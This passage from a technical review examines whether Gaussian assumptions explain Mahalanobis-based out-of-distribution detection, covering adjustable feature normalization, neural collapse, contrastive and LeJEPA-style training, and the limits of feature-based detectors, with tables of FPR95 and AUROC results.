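The covariance was usually negative, so long deviations tended to lie along high-variance directions, which add less to the score per unit of length. Gaussian features with unequal variances would behave the same way, because their longest deviations usually come from the directions that vary most.

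The Gaussian assumption also predicts how large the instability should be. If every class is Gaussian with the shared covariance, the distance of an image from its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution, and the variance of its logarithm is about 2 divided by the number of features. With 768 features, distances would typically vary by only about 5% from image to image. Heavy tails and unequal class covariances both increase this variation, so instability could serve as a test of Gaussian fit, although Janiak and colleagues do not use it that way.

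They checked the decomposition by changing one part at a time. Rotating the deviations changed the variability of the stretch without changing the size of the deviations. Giving every image the same shares $p_i$ removed that variability completely. These checks confirm the algebra, but they do not show that lower instability improves detection.

The link from instability to $m$ and $|s|$ is weaker. The paper fits a formula to the instability measured under different feature scalings, using the logarithm of $m$, the slope and the curvature of the spectrum. Although the three coefficients are fitted separately for each network, the rank correlation between the formula and the measured values varies widely between networks, with a median of only about 0.54. The paper calls this high agreement, which seems too generous.

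### Adjustable normalization

Mahalanobis++, the normalization that Müller and Hein proposed in 2025, removes all differences in feature length. Janiak and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree by mapping each feature vector $z$ to

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

before they compute the class means and covariance. The direction stays the same and the length changes from $r$ to $r^{1-\beta}$. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every vector has length one. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 16 and 64 get lengths of 4 and 8, so the longer one is now twice as long as the shorter instead of four times.

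Outside this range, for example with β = −1, the lengths become 256 and 4,096, which exaggerates the difference. With β = 2 they become 1/16 and 1/64, so the longer vector becomes the shorter one.

The user has to choose β without OOD images. The 2025 version trained a regression model to predict it. The 2026 version uses a simpler rule, based on held-out ImageNet training images:

1. Rescale the features with each of 17 values of β, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and compute $m|s|$ each time.
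2. Average the products at the two ends of the range.
3. Choose the value of β between the ends whose product lies farthest from that average.

If the product is 0.07 at one end, 0.09 at the other and peaks at 0.13 when β = 0.75, the rule gives 0.75. When the curve has no clear turning point, the rule gives the β with the largest product instead.

For most networks, the chosen turning point is a maximum. This is puzzling because when Janiak and colleagues compared networks, those with a smaller product had better detection. They acknowledge that a relationship across networks need not hold as β changes within one network. The β experiment is closer to a controlled test than the comparison across networks, since it changes a single network's geometry while keeping its training fixed. If a low product caused good detection, the rule should select minima. The product therefore seems to be a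 useful marker whose meaning depends on the setting, and the rule is empirical.

The table gives the average FPR95 on five OOD sets, for the 12 networks in the main results and the 21 in the full results.

| Detector | Networks | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 12 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 12 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 21 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
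| Relative Mahalanobis | 21 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.3 |

Most of the gain comes from normalization itself, and choosing β adds less than a point. On the 12 networks, choosing β instead of fixing it at 1 improved the plain distance more on near-OOD sets (from 59.0% to 57.8%) than on far-OOD sets (from 20.6% to 20.2%).

Some networks changed more than the average. With the plain distance, the chosen β beat both fixed values on 10 of the 21 networks, tied with the better one on four, and did worse than the better one on seven. For an EVA02-B without any supervised training, the chosen β improved the result to 40.6%, from 53.4% at β = 0 and 44.6% at β = 1. For the larger EVA02-L, the chosen β gave 40.2%, worse than the 37.0% from leaving the features unchanged.

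Always picking the better of β = 0 and β = 1 for each network would give an average of 37.3%, almost the same as the rule. A user could not make that choice without OOD images, so the rule has practical value. But much of that value may come from avoiding normalization where it hurts detection. On the fine-tuned ViT-L, for example, full normalization raises FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the rule keeps it at 25.3%.

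### What the best β implies for the Gaussian account

Janiak and colleagues searched for the β that gave the lowest FPR95 on each test set. The best values varied widely, from negative to above 1.

Values of β between 0 and 1 are compatible with the Gaussian account, because Gaussian vectors do not all have the same length. The spread of the logarithm of the length is proportional to $1-\beta$. If a network's feature lengths vary by about 30% and a fitted Gaussian would produce 5%, a β of about 0.83 would match the two. For a network with regular lengths, such as the augreg ViT, the best β would be near zero. Making the lengths look Gaussian would therefore often require less than full normalization.

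Negative values of β are much harder to explain this way. They increase the variation in length, which was already greater than a Gaussian would produce in most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined. If a negative β improves detection on such a network, the likelier explanation is that length helps to separate those OOD images from ID ones, and that a negative β increases the effect of length on the score.

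The best β also depended on the OOD set. Only the OOD features differed between test sets, as in the experiment by Abdelzad and colleagues, so Gaussian fit alone cannot explain the results.

The instability results allow for the possibility that a property of the ID features still matters. Instability rose with β in a ViT and fell in a BEiTv2 and a CLIP network. In the fine-tuned versions of these networks, full normalization generally moved FPR95, where lower is better, in the same direction. FPR95 rose for the ViT-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining (35.7% to 38.7%) and fell for BEiTv2 (40.2% to 37.6%) and CLIP (40.2% to 38.2%). When normalization helps, it may therefore do so by making scores for familiar images more consistent. Exactly Gaussian classes would also give very consistent scores, so a better Gaussian fit and better detection can appear together even if detection doesn't require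 fully Gaussian features.

### Training from scratch against fine-tuning

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier) examines whether the same kinds of detector perform best on a small network trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned transformer. The small network is a VGG-13, an older convolutional design, and the transformer is a pretrained ViT. Both were trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader groups, and Tiny ImageNet.

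The comparison sorts the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of a separate CLIP network. It measures how often a system would accept a failure, averaged over all thresholds. The OOD comparisons leave out ID images that the network misclassified, so flagging ordinary mistakes does not improve a detector's score. Statistical tests on the rankings identify the detectors that the tests cannot distinguish from the best one.

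On the VGG-13, logit-based scores such as energy and the largest logit did well on near-OOD sets, as did NNGuide, which also uses nearest neighbours. On mid and far sets, the leading detectors were those that use feature geometry, namely NNGuide, fDBD and class-typical matching, which compares an input's features with those typical of each class.

On the ViT, class-typical matching lost much of its advantage. The most consistent detectors were GradNorm, which uses the size of a loss gradient, and a kernel version of principal component analysis, which flags features it reconstructs poorly from the main patterns in the training data. ViM was competitive on near and far sets but not on mid ones. The paper's conclusion rates probability-based scores on the ViT more favorably than its abstract does, so the ranking is less clear for the ViT than for the VGG-13.

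Claros Olivares and Brockmeier included the Mahalanobis detector in their comparison but did not single it out as a winner on either network. They suggest that fine-tuning reshapes the class clusters, which makes a typical example of each class less useful as a reference point, but they did not measure the clusters to check this. The VGG-13 and the ViT also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the change in winners can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. Nor did they fully rule out that some OOD classes appeared in the ViT's pretraining data.

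On both networks, probability-based scores were best at recognising misclassified ID images. The choice of network mattered much more for unfamiliar images than for these mistakes.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so before fine-tuning its features reflect topic, style and wording without reference to any set of classes. Fine-tuning it as a classifier makes the features cluster by label. This should suit a detector that fits one Gaussian per class, but it could also weaken differences in topic or style that would have helped the detector recognize an unfamiliar text.

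Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, found that fine-tuning helped detect user requests that match none of a dialogue system's known intents. On three datasets, fine-tuned transformers gave the best results, and the Mahalanobis distance beat the other detectors by a wide margin. Their explanation is that fine-tuning makes the features of familiar requests more homogeneous, so unfamiliar requests stand out.

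Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested eight pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that distance-based detectors worked almost perfectly on pretrained models without fine-tuning when the OOD text came from a different domain. FPR95 was 0% in many cases, and the fine-tuned models did worse.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A request with an unknown intent can resemble the known requests in style and vocabulary, so the detector needs features that separate intents. Text from another domain differs in ways that pretraining captures, so learning class labels adds little.

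Image and text results agree on the harder task. Fine-tuning improved the plain Mahalanobis distance on NINCO for every checkpoint that Müller and Hein tested, much as it helped with unknown intents. The results differ on the easier task, since none of those image checkpoints was close to perfect before fine-tuning, and each failed at least 11 of the 17 unit tests, which use synthetic noise. Synthetic noise is not a close match for text from another domain, but the pattern is similar on iNaturalist's photographs of plants, where fine-tuning lowered the plain distance's FPR95 from 15.8% to 5.8% for Janiak and colleagues' ViT-B, and from 30.8% to 17.9% for their EVA02-B.

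The text models in these studies are also far smaller than today's large language models, which usually generate text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Without labels, there are no obvious classes to fit Gaussians to, so a Mahalanobis detector for a large language model would need another way to group activations, or would have to fit a single Gaussian to the activations from all in-distribution text.

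## Training methods meant to make the assumptions hold

Some researchers change training so that the features fit a detector's assumptions. If a new loss moves the features closer to the assumed shape and detection improves on the same test sets, the change in shape may have helped. Better detection alone is weaker evidence, because a new loss can also change accuracy, feature length and the position of OOD features.

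### Feature collapse and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps an unfamiliar image to the same feature vector as a familiar one. Any detector that uses only those features must then give both images the same score. Feature collapse differs from neural collapse, which concerns only the training features.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) combines spectral normalization with residual blocks, which add their input $x$ to a learned function $g(x)$. Spectral normalization scales down a layer's weights so that the layer can't stretch the difference between two inputs by more than a set factor. After training, the method fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class and treats low-density inputs as unfamiliar.

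Residual blocks matter because they can stop distances from shrinking to zero. If $g$ stretches differences by at most a factor $c<1$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$

$$(1-c)\|x-y\|\ \le\ \|x+g(x)-y-g(y)\|\ \le\ (1+c)\|x-y\|$$

With $c=0.5$, each block preserves at least half of the distance, but ten blocks together are only guaranteed to preserve about a thousandth of it. The lower bound also can't hold for a whole network over all possible images. A ResNet-18 maps the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 512 features, and any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 512 gives the same output for some different inputs. Spectral normalization therefore makes feature collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

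Nothing in this training pushes the features of a class towards a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussians are fitted after training, as in the Mahalanobis detector, but with a separate covariance for each class. If spectral normalization improves detection, the most likely reason is that it keeps OOD features farther from ID features, which could happen without changing how well the Gaussians fit.

### Normalizing features during training

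In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) made a smaller change to training by dividing each feature vector by its length before the last layer. They tested the result on the benchmark from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Neural collapse appeared earlier, and detection was as good or better after much less training. They did not claim that collapse was the only cause of the detection results.

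In an ordinary classifier, doubling the length of a correctly classified feature vector raises the network's confidence (ignoring the biases) without bringing the vector any closer to its class's direction. Normalizing features during training fixes their length, so they have to line up with their class to lower the loss. This is probably why normalization would speed up collapse. Müller and Hein instead normalize features after training, which leaves the network unchanged.

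Harun, Gallardo and Kanan later measured both collapse and detection in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained two versions of VGG17, an older convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes, one with and one without normalization of the features just before the classifier. Normalization lowered NC1, the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, from 0.579 to 0.393. Average FPR95 over eight OOD sets fell from 68.9% to 65.1%. This supports Haas and colleagues, although the 3.8-point improvement is modest given how much random seeds can change detection. Normalization did not strengthen every part of collapse, since the classifier's weights lined up less well with the class means (NC3 rose from 0.349 to 0.468).

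### Contrastive training on a sphere

Contrastive methods also normalize features during training, but with a more deliberate choice of geometry. In *SSD* (2021), Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal trained a network without labels, grouped its training features into clusters, and scored new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. With a single cluster, this is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training features, the case that the theory of contrastive losses supports best.

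CIDER, by Ming, Sun and colleagues (2023), uses class labels. One loss term pushes the class centres apart on the sphere, and another pulls each normalized feature $z$ towards the centre $\mu_y$ of its own class $y$:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{z\cdot\mu_c/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant. The formula gives the correct class probabilities if each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, restricted to the sphere. All classes share the same $\tau$, so they have the same spread. CIDER thus builds in spherical versions of Gaussian classes and a shared covariance.

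The loss does not force the features to follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, since other class distributions fit the same softmax formula. Checking whether the trained features come close to it requires measuring them.

*Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared CIDER with older and newer methods on a Wide ResNet. The table gives FPR95 for some of them. Outlier exposure trains the network to make uniform predictions on a large auxiliary set of OOD images.

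| Training and detector | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 40.7 | 75.2 | 77.7 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary, nearest neighbours | 40.6 | 76.8 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| CIDER | 21.4 | 52.1 | 16.5 | 82.7 |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbours | 13.0 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 63.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.4 | 37.8 | 38.7 | 52.5 |
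| Outlier exposure with Wu and colleagues' losses | 2.5 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 48.2 |

Both contrastive methods did much better on average than either distance-based detector did on an ordinary network, but CIDER's gain was very uneven. Trained on CIFAR-100, CIDER cut FPR95 on house numbers by 55 points compared with nearest neighbours, but did slightly worse on the scenes in Places365. The ID features were the same in both tests, so their shape can't explain the difference.

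The supervised contrastive row comes from an earlier paper, so its lead over CIDER may partly reflect a different set-up. Outlier exposure beat both on average, but it uses 300,000 extra images that the contrastive methods do not. All five OOD sets in these averages differ clearly from the training classes, so the results are little evidence of how well the methods detect near-OOD inputs.

Müller and Hein's work with a supervised contrastive ResNet-50 showed the need to check feature norms before applying a Mahalanobis detector to a contrastively trained network.

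### Setting the strength of collapse

Harun and colleagues wanted strong collapse for detection but weak collapse for transfer to new classes, so they put the two in different layers. They divided the network into an encoder, a two-layer projector and a classifier. In the encoder, an extra loss counteracts collapse by pushing each feature away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. They set the projector's weights to the symmetric frame of full neural collapse, froze them during training, and normalized the projector's output.

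In the VGG17, the encoder had an NC1 of 2.175 and an FPR95 of 87.6%, while the projector had an NC1 of 0.393 and an FPR95 of 65.1%. Across the network's layers, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77). But later layers also separate the classes better, so depth could produce much of this correlation.

Comparing whole networks avoids that problem. The table shows how NC1 and FPR95 changed with the design, with the energy score as the detector in every case. Lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

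| Network | Change | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network → full method | 0.766 → 0.393 | 94.9 → 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network → full method | 1.11 → 0.341 | 97.4 → 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network → full method | 2.467 → 2.748 | 90.2 → 83.2 |
| VGG17 | Trained projector → frozen projector | 0.498 → 0.393 | 74.0 → 65.1 |
| VGG17 | One projector layer → two | 0.375 → 0.393 | 87.4 → 65.1 |
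| VGG17 | Standard projector → wider projector | 0.393 → 0.320 | 65.1 → 69.7 |

Three of the six changes fit the claim that stronger collapse improves detection, and the other three go against it. In the vision transformer, the full method improved detection by seven points while collapse became slightly weaker. Adding a second projector layer lowered FPR95 by 22 points but barely changed NC1.

Across the five VGG17 versions with different projectors (including the one without normalization), the rank correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is about −0.3, so the more collapsed versions were if anything slightly worse at detection. Five networks are far too few to establish a trend. But the frozen projector clearly helps detection in a way that NC1 does not capture. None of the other three collapse measures ranks the five versions in order of FPR95 either.

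The ordinary networks are also a very weak baseline. Scoring images at random would give an FPR95 of 95%, and the energy score was no better than that on the VGG17 and worse on the ResNet-18. One possible reason is label smoothing, which Harun and colleagues used in all their networks because earlier work had found that it strengthens collapse. Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing damages scores based on logits, such as the energy score. Some of the method's large gain may therefore come from undoing a problem in the classifier's outputs.

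### Moving the unfamiliar features instead

Neural collapse describes ID features only. Wu and colleagues added a loss that acts on OOD features directly, using the auxiliary images from outlier exposure. With $z$ as the normalized feature of an auxiliary image and $w_c$ as the normalized weight vector of class $c$, their separation loss is

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}|z\cdot w_c|$$

The loss is zero when the feature is orthogonal to every class's weight vector. Under neural collapse, ID features lie in the space that these vectors span, so the OOD features end up in other dimensions. A second loss, for clustering, aligns each ID feature with the weight vector of its own class, which should strengthen collapse. The table shows FPR95, averaged over the same five OOD sets, as each loss is added to outlier exposure.

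| Losses | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.36 | 37.77 |
| With clustering | 3.62 | 39.91 |
| With separation | 2.65 | 33.30 |
| With both | 2.49 | 29.47 |

Clustering alone made detection slightly worse, but adding it to the separation loss lowered FPR95 by almost four points on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that tighter ID classes do little by themselves to increase the gap between ID and OOD features.

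They also measured that gap, which few of these studies do. In an ordinary network, the cosine between a feature and the weight vector of its predicted class averaged 0.69 for ID images and 0.47 for unseen OOD images. After training with both losses, the averages were 0.75 and almost exactly zero. With outlier exposure alone, the averages differed by 0.47, compared with 0.75 for the full method.

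Another of their measures fits the account less well. The part of a feature vector outside the space spanned by the class weights should be small for ID images, but it grew from 0.19 to 0.43. For OOD images it grew from 0.32 to 0.86, so the gap between the two widened from 0.13 to 0.43, but outlier exposure alone had already produced a gap of 0.42. The added losses improved the alignment with individual classes much more than the separation of ID and OOD features into different dimensions.

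The separation loss also affects the predictions, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a feature is orthogonal to every weight vector, its logits equal the classifier's biases, and the softmax output is close to uniform when the biases are similar. Outlier exposure trains the network towards the same output, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of moving the features from the benefit of pushing the predictions harder towards uniform.

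On ImageNet-1K, with a subset of ImageNet-21K as auxiliary images, the gains over outlier exposure were smaller. FPR95 fell from 59.7% to 56.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 57.5% to 56.9% for a vision transformer.

### Why studies disagree about collapse

The clearest clue is that the clustering loss helped or hurt on CIFAR-100 depending on whether another loss was moving the OOD features away. The network and test sets were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the reversal. The effect of tighter classes evidently depends on what happens to OOD features at the same time, but Wu and colleagues did not report NC1 for each combination, so we don't know how much collapse the clustering loss added.

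The apparent effect of collapse on detection also depends on which layers are examined. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalization in the VGG17's encoder with group normalization, which does not depend on the other images in a batch. The encoder's NC1 rose from 1.401 to 2.175, meaning weaker collapse, while FPR95 at the projector fell from 69.5% to 65.1%. Measuring collapse only in the encoder would suggest that it hurts detection, while comparing the encoder with the projector would suggest the opposite.

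The choice of detector could produce further disagreement. These two studies scored their networks mainly with logits and softmax probabilities, whereas a Mahalanobis detector inverts the covariance matrix that collapse shrinks towards zero. A frozen projector that helps the energy score might therefore help or harm a Mahalanobis detector on the same features. Testing both detectors on Harun and colleagues' networks would settle this with little extra work.

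### Four losses under one protocol

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, kept much more of the experimental setup fixed. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the OpenOOD datasets with four losses, using SGD throughout and repeating training five times for each loss.

Cross-entropy is the standard loss. Prototype loss classifies an image by its distance to a learned centre for each class. Triplet loss takes an image, a second from the same class and a third from a different class, and pushes the first to be closer to the second than to the third by a set margin. Average-precision loss rewards ranking the images of a class above all others. The table gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

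| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Average precision | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |
| Triplet | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |

Triplet and average-precision losses were slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy was the most reliable as the number of classes grew. Triplet loss did badly on ImageNet-200, where its accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to find when there are many classes.

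The prototype loss is the most relevant to the Gaussian assumption. It gives class $c$, with centre $m_c$, the probability

$$p_c=\frac{e^{-\tau\|z-m_c\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\tau\|z-m_k\|^2}}$$

which is exactly right if the classes are equally common Gaussians with a variance of $1/(2\tau)$ in every direction. An added term pulls features towards their class centre. Despite this, prototype loss had a lower AUROC than cross-entropy in five of the six comparisons.

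That is weaker evidence against the Gaussian assumption than it looks, because the detector used the highest class probability or the entropy of the probabilities instead of the Gaussian density. Those probabilities depend only on differences between squared distances to the class centres. With two classes and the paper's $\tau$ of 0.1, an input at squared distances of 0 and 100 from the two centres gets a top probability above 99.99%, and so does an input at 1,000 and 1,100. A Mahalanobis detector would detect that the second input is far from both classes, but this one can't.

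The term that tightens the classes had a weight of only 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the other datasets, values chosen for classification accuracy. Genç and colleagues did not measure feature geometry, and they say that their results compare pairs of loss and scoring rule. The study is a good reason to keep cross-entropy as a default with these scores, but it doesn't show whether prototype training would help a detector that relies on Gaussian classes.

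### Pushing all embeddings towards one Gaussian

The most literal attempt to produce Gaussian features is *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), a self-supervised learning method. One loss term brings the embeddings of different views of an image together, and another, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings of all images towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this distribution minimizes the expected error on later tasks that are unknown during training.

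SIGReg avoids estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions. As *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) explains, a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is a standard one-dimensional Gaussian, so the method draws random directions and checks each projection. For a direction $a$ and a batch of $n$ embeddings $z_i$, the penalty is

$$\int w(t)\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\mathrm{i}t\,a\cdot z_i}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2dt$$

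The sum estimates the projection's characteristic function, which determines the projection's distribution. The characteristic function of a standard Gaussian is $e^{-t^2/2}$. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that training does not reach this target. Throughout training, the embeddings varied along far fewer effective dimensions than were available. In a separate experiment with 64-dimensional embeddings and batches of 256, they searched for batches that would satisfy SIGReg despite being confined to a subspace. Every batch they found with 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those with only 32.

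Drawing more directions did not help. If the embeddings fill $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly, the variance of their projections differs between directions, and those differences have a variance of $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$. Estimating a variance from $n$ images adds noise of about $2/n$. With 48 of 64 dimensions filled, the differences between directions have a variance of 0.010, while a batch of 256 adds noise of 0.008, so the missing dimensions are hard to tell from noise. A batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002.

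A stronger penalty would not remove the second obstacle, which is that training makes an embedding's length depend on its direction. Under an isotropic Gaussian, the two are independent. The term that aligns views is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the length of image $i$'s embeddings and $D_i$ is how much the directions of its views disagree. If two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2, the sum is 8 when the second image gets the shorter length and 17 when the first does. Training therefore shortens the embeddings of ambiguous images, such as partly hidden animals.

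Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length and direction, and an optional penalty on dependence between them. The table shows results for a ViT-B on 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over three seeds. A higher dependence score means a larger departure from the isotropic Gaussian in this respect.

| Regularizer | Accuracy | Dependence of length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92 | 86.8 |
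| Length, direction and independence | 79.98 | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00 | 114.7 |

The detection literature has few experiments like this one, which changes one part of the fit and measures both the fit and the outcome. Enforcing independence brought the embeddings closer to the Gaussian and lowered classification accuracy by about one point. The experiment did not measure detection, which could respond differently.

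*LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists recent proposals to use other target distributions, including rectified Gaussians, Gaussians confined to a subspace, and uniform distributions on a sphere. Its own method matches a distribution within each of several neighbourhoods found by clustering. This method is closer to a Mahalanobis detector's assumption of one distribution per class, although the clusters need not match the classes.

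These networks can be used to estimate how common an input is in the training data. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes JEPA-SCORE, which adds up the logarithms of the singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that records how small changes to an input change its embedding. In an invertible network, this sum equals the log of the Jacobian's determinant, and adding it to the log density of the embedding gives the log density of the input. If the embeddings are Gaussian, their density is known. Real encoders are not invertible, so the score is only a stand-in for density, but Balestriero and colleagues found in earlier work that it is higher in denser regions of the data. *LeCellModel* (2026) trains with SIGReg on gene-expression data and uses the score to estimate the density of cell states.

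Das and Chaudhari tested detection directly, on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K with PolarReg, a refined version of their penalties on length and direction. They scored each image by the length of its 256-dimensional embedding. Training pushes these lengths towards those of a standard Gaussian, so about 95% of ID images should have embeddings longer than 14.8. A user could therefore set the threshold without calibration images.

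AUROC was 80% for galaxies, 81% for aerial scenes, 82% for chest X-rays, 91% for abdominal scans and 95% for retina images. It was 99% for ImageNet photographs pixelated into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, but 50% for mild blur, which the network is trained to ignore. Das and Chaudhari expect unfamiliar images to have short embeddings because their views disagree more. The detection signal thus comes from the same link between length and ambiguity that keeps the embeddings from following an isotropic Gaussian.

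These detection results cover only PolarReg, so we can't tell whether it detects better than LeJEPA. The test sets from other domains are also very unlike ImageNet. If PolarReg gave long embeddings to photographs like NINCO's, as many of the supervised networks that Müller and Hein examined did, a score that flags only short embeddings would miss them.

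## Whether a good fit is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs

A Mahalanobis detector requires ID features to follow the assumed Gaussian distributions and OOD features to fall where those distributions have low density. Training methods such as LeJEPA aim at the first condition. Meeting it does not guarantee the second, which also depends on inputs that were absent from training.

### A perfect fit with worse-than-chance detection

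Suppose a network has a single feature, which follows a standard normal distribution exactly for ID inputs. For OOD inputs the feature is also normal with a mean of zero, but its standard deviation is 0.5. The detector uses the correct ID distribution and treats inputs far from the mean as suspicious. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, AUROC is the probability that an OOD feature $Z_2/2$ lies farther out than an ID feature $Z_1$:

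$$P\left(\tfrac12|Z_2|>|Z_1|\right)=P\left(\left|\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\right|>2\right)=1-\frac2\pi\arctan 2\approx 0.295$$

The arctangent appears because the ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution. The detector is worse than chance despite its perfect fit. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also accepts 99.99% of OOD inputs. With ten independent features of this kind, AUROC falls to about 0.02.

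Reversing the score would raise AUROC to 0.705. But if the OOD standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.5, the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.295 and the original score 0.705. The ID data are identical in both cases, so they can't determine which score is better.

The best score for separating two known distributions is the ratio of their densities, $p_{\text{out}}(z)/p_{\text{in}}(z)$. A Mahalanobis detector models only $p_{\text{in}}$. It still ranks inputs correctly if $p_{\text{out}}$ is roughly constant wherever features occur, since a low ID density then means a high ratio. The detector therefore relies on OOD features being spread out and not concentrated near the class means, as well as on the classes being Gaussian. Müller and Hein broke this condition on OOD features in a real network by shortening the OOD feature vectors until the detector accepted all of them.

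A below-chance AUROC can also come from a faulty test set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 32.6%. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data and in the data used to fit the detector. Removing memos from both raised the detector's AUROC to 91.1% and that of a plain Mahalanobis detector from 55.5% to 93.7%. This is one independent researcher's audit, but it is a good reason to check the data before attributing a low AUROC to the features.

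### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based detectors have a problem no scoring rule can fix. These detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks can discard everything that distinguishes a truck from a dog. If it does, some dogs will have the same features as trucks, and no function of those features can tell those dogs from trucks.

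In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. Images of dogs produced features that overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. A network that also had to separate cats from dogs would have needed different features.

They then measured the overlap in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (two ResNets and two vision transformers). For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle. Real detectors don't have access to the OOD examples it was trained on. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

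The linear oracle's error is an estimate of the overlap, not a strict lower limit on the error of every detector, because a linear oracle can miss differences that a curved boundary would detect. In the one-feature example above, a linear oracle would have an AUROC of 0.5, while scoring inputs by their closeness to zero gives 0.705.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, partly answers this objection by also training small neural networks as probes. Their AUROC averaged 54.2%, compared with 54.3% for linear probes and 55.3% for the best distance-based detector in each setting. Since even probes trained on labelled OOD examples did no better than these detectors, the features probably contain little information that any detector could use.

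Overlap explains only part of the error on images. Li and colleagues also gave the Mahalanobis detector an unfair advantage. They found the principal components of ID and OOD features together and kept whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the highest AUROC. This improved AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle. The features contained useful differences, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance mixed them with many directions irrelevant to the task.

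A user can't copy this selection, because the useful components depend on the OOD set. For a small vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

### Worse fit, better detection

In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed the fit for a ResNet-50 while keeping its features fixed. They started with the Mahalanobis detector's model and moved its covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which does not reflect how much the features vary in each direction. At each step, the model assigned lower likelihood to ID test images, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose.

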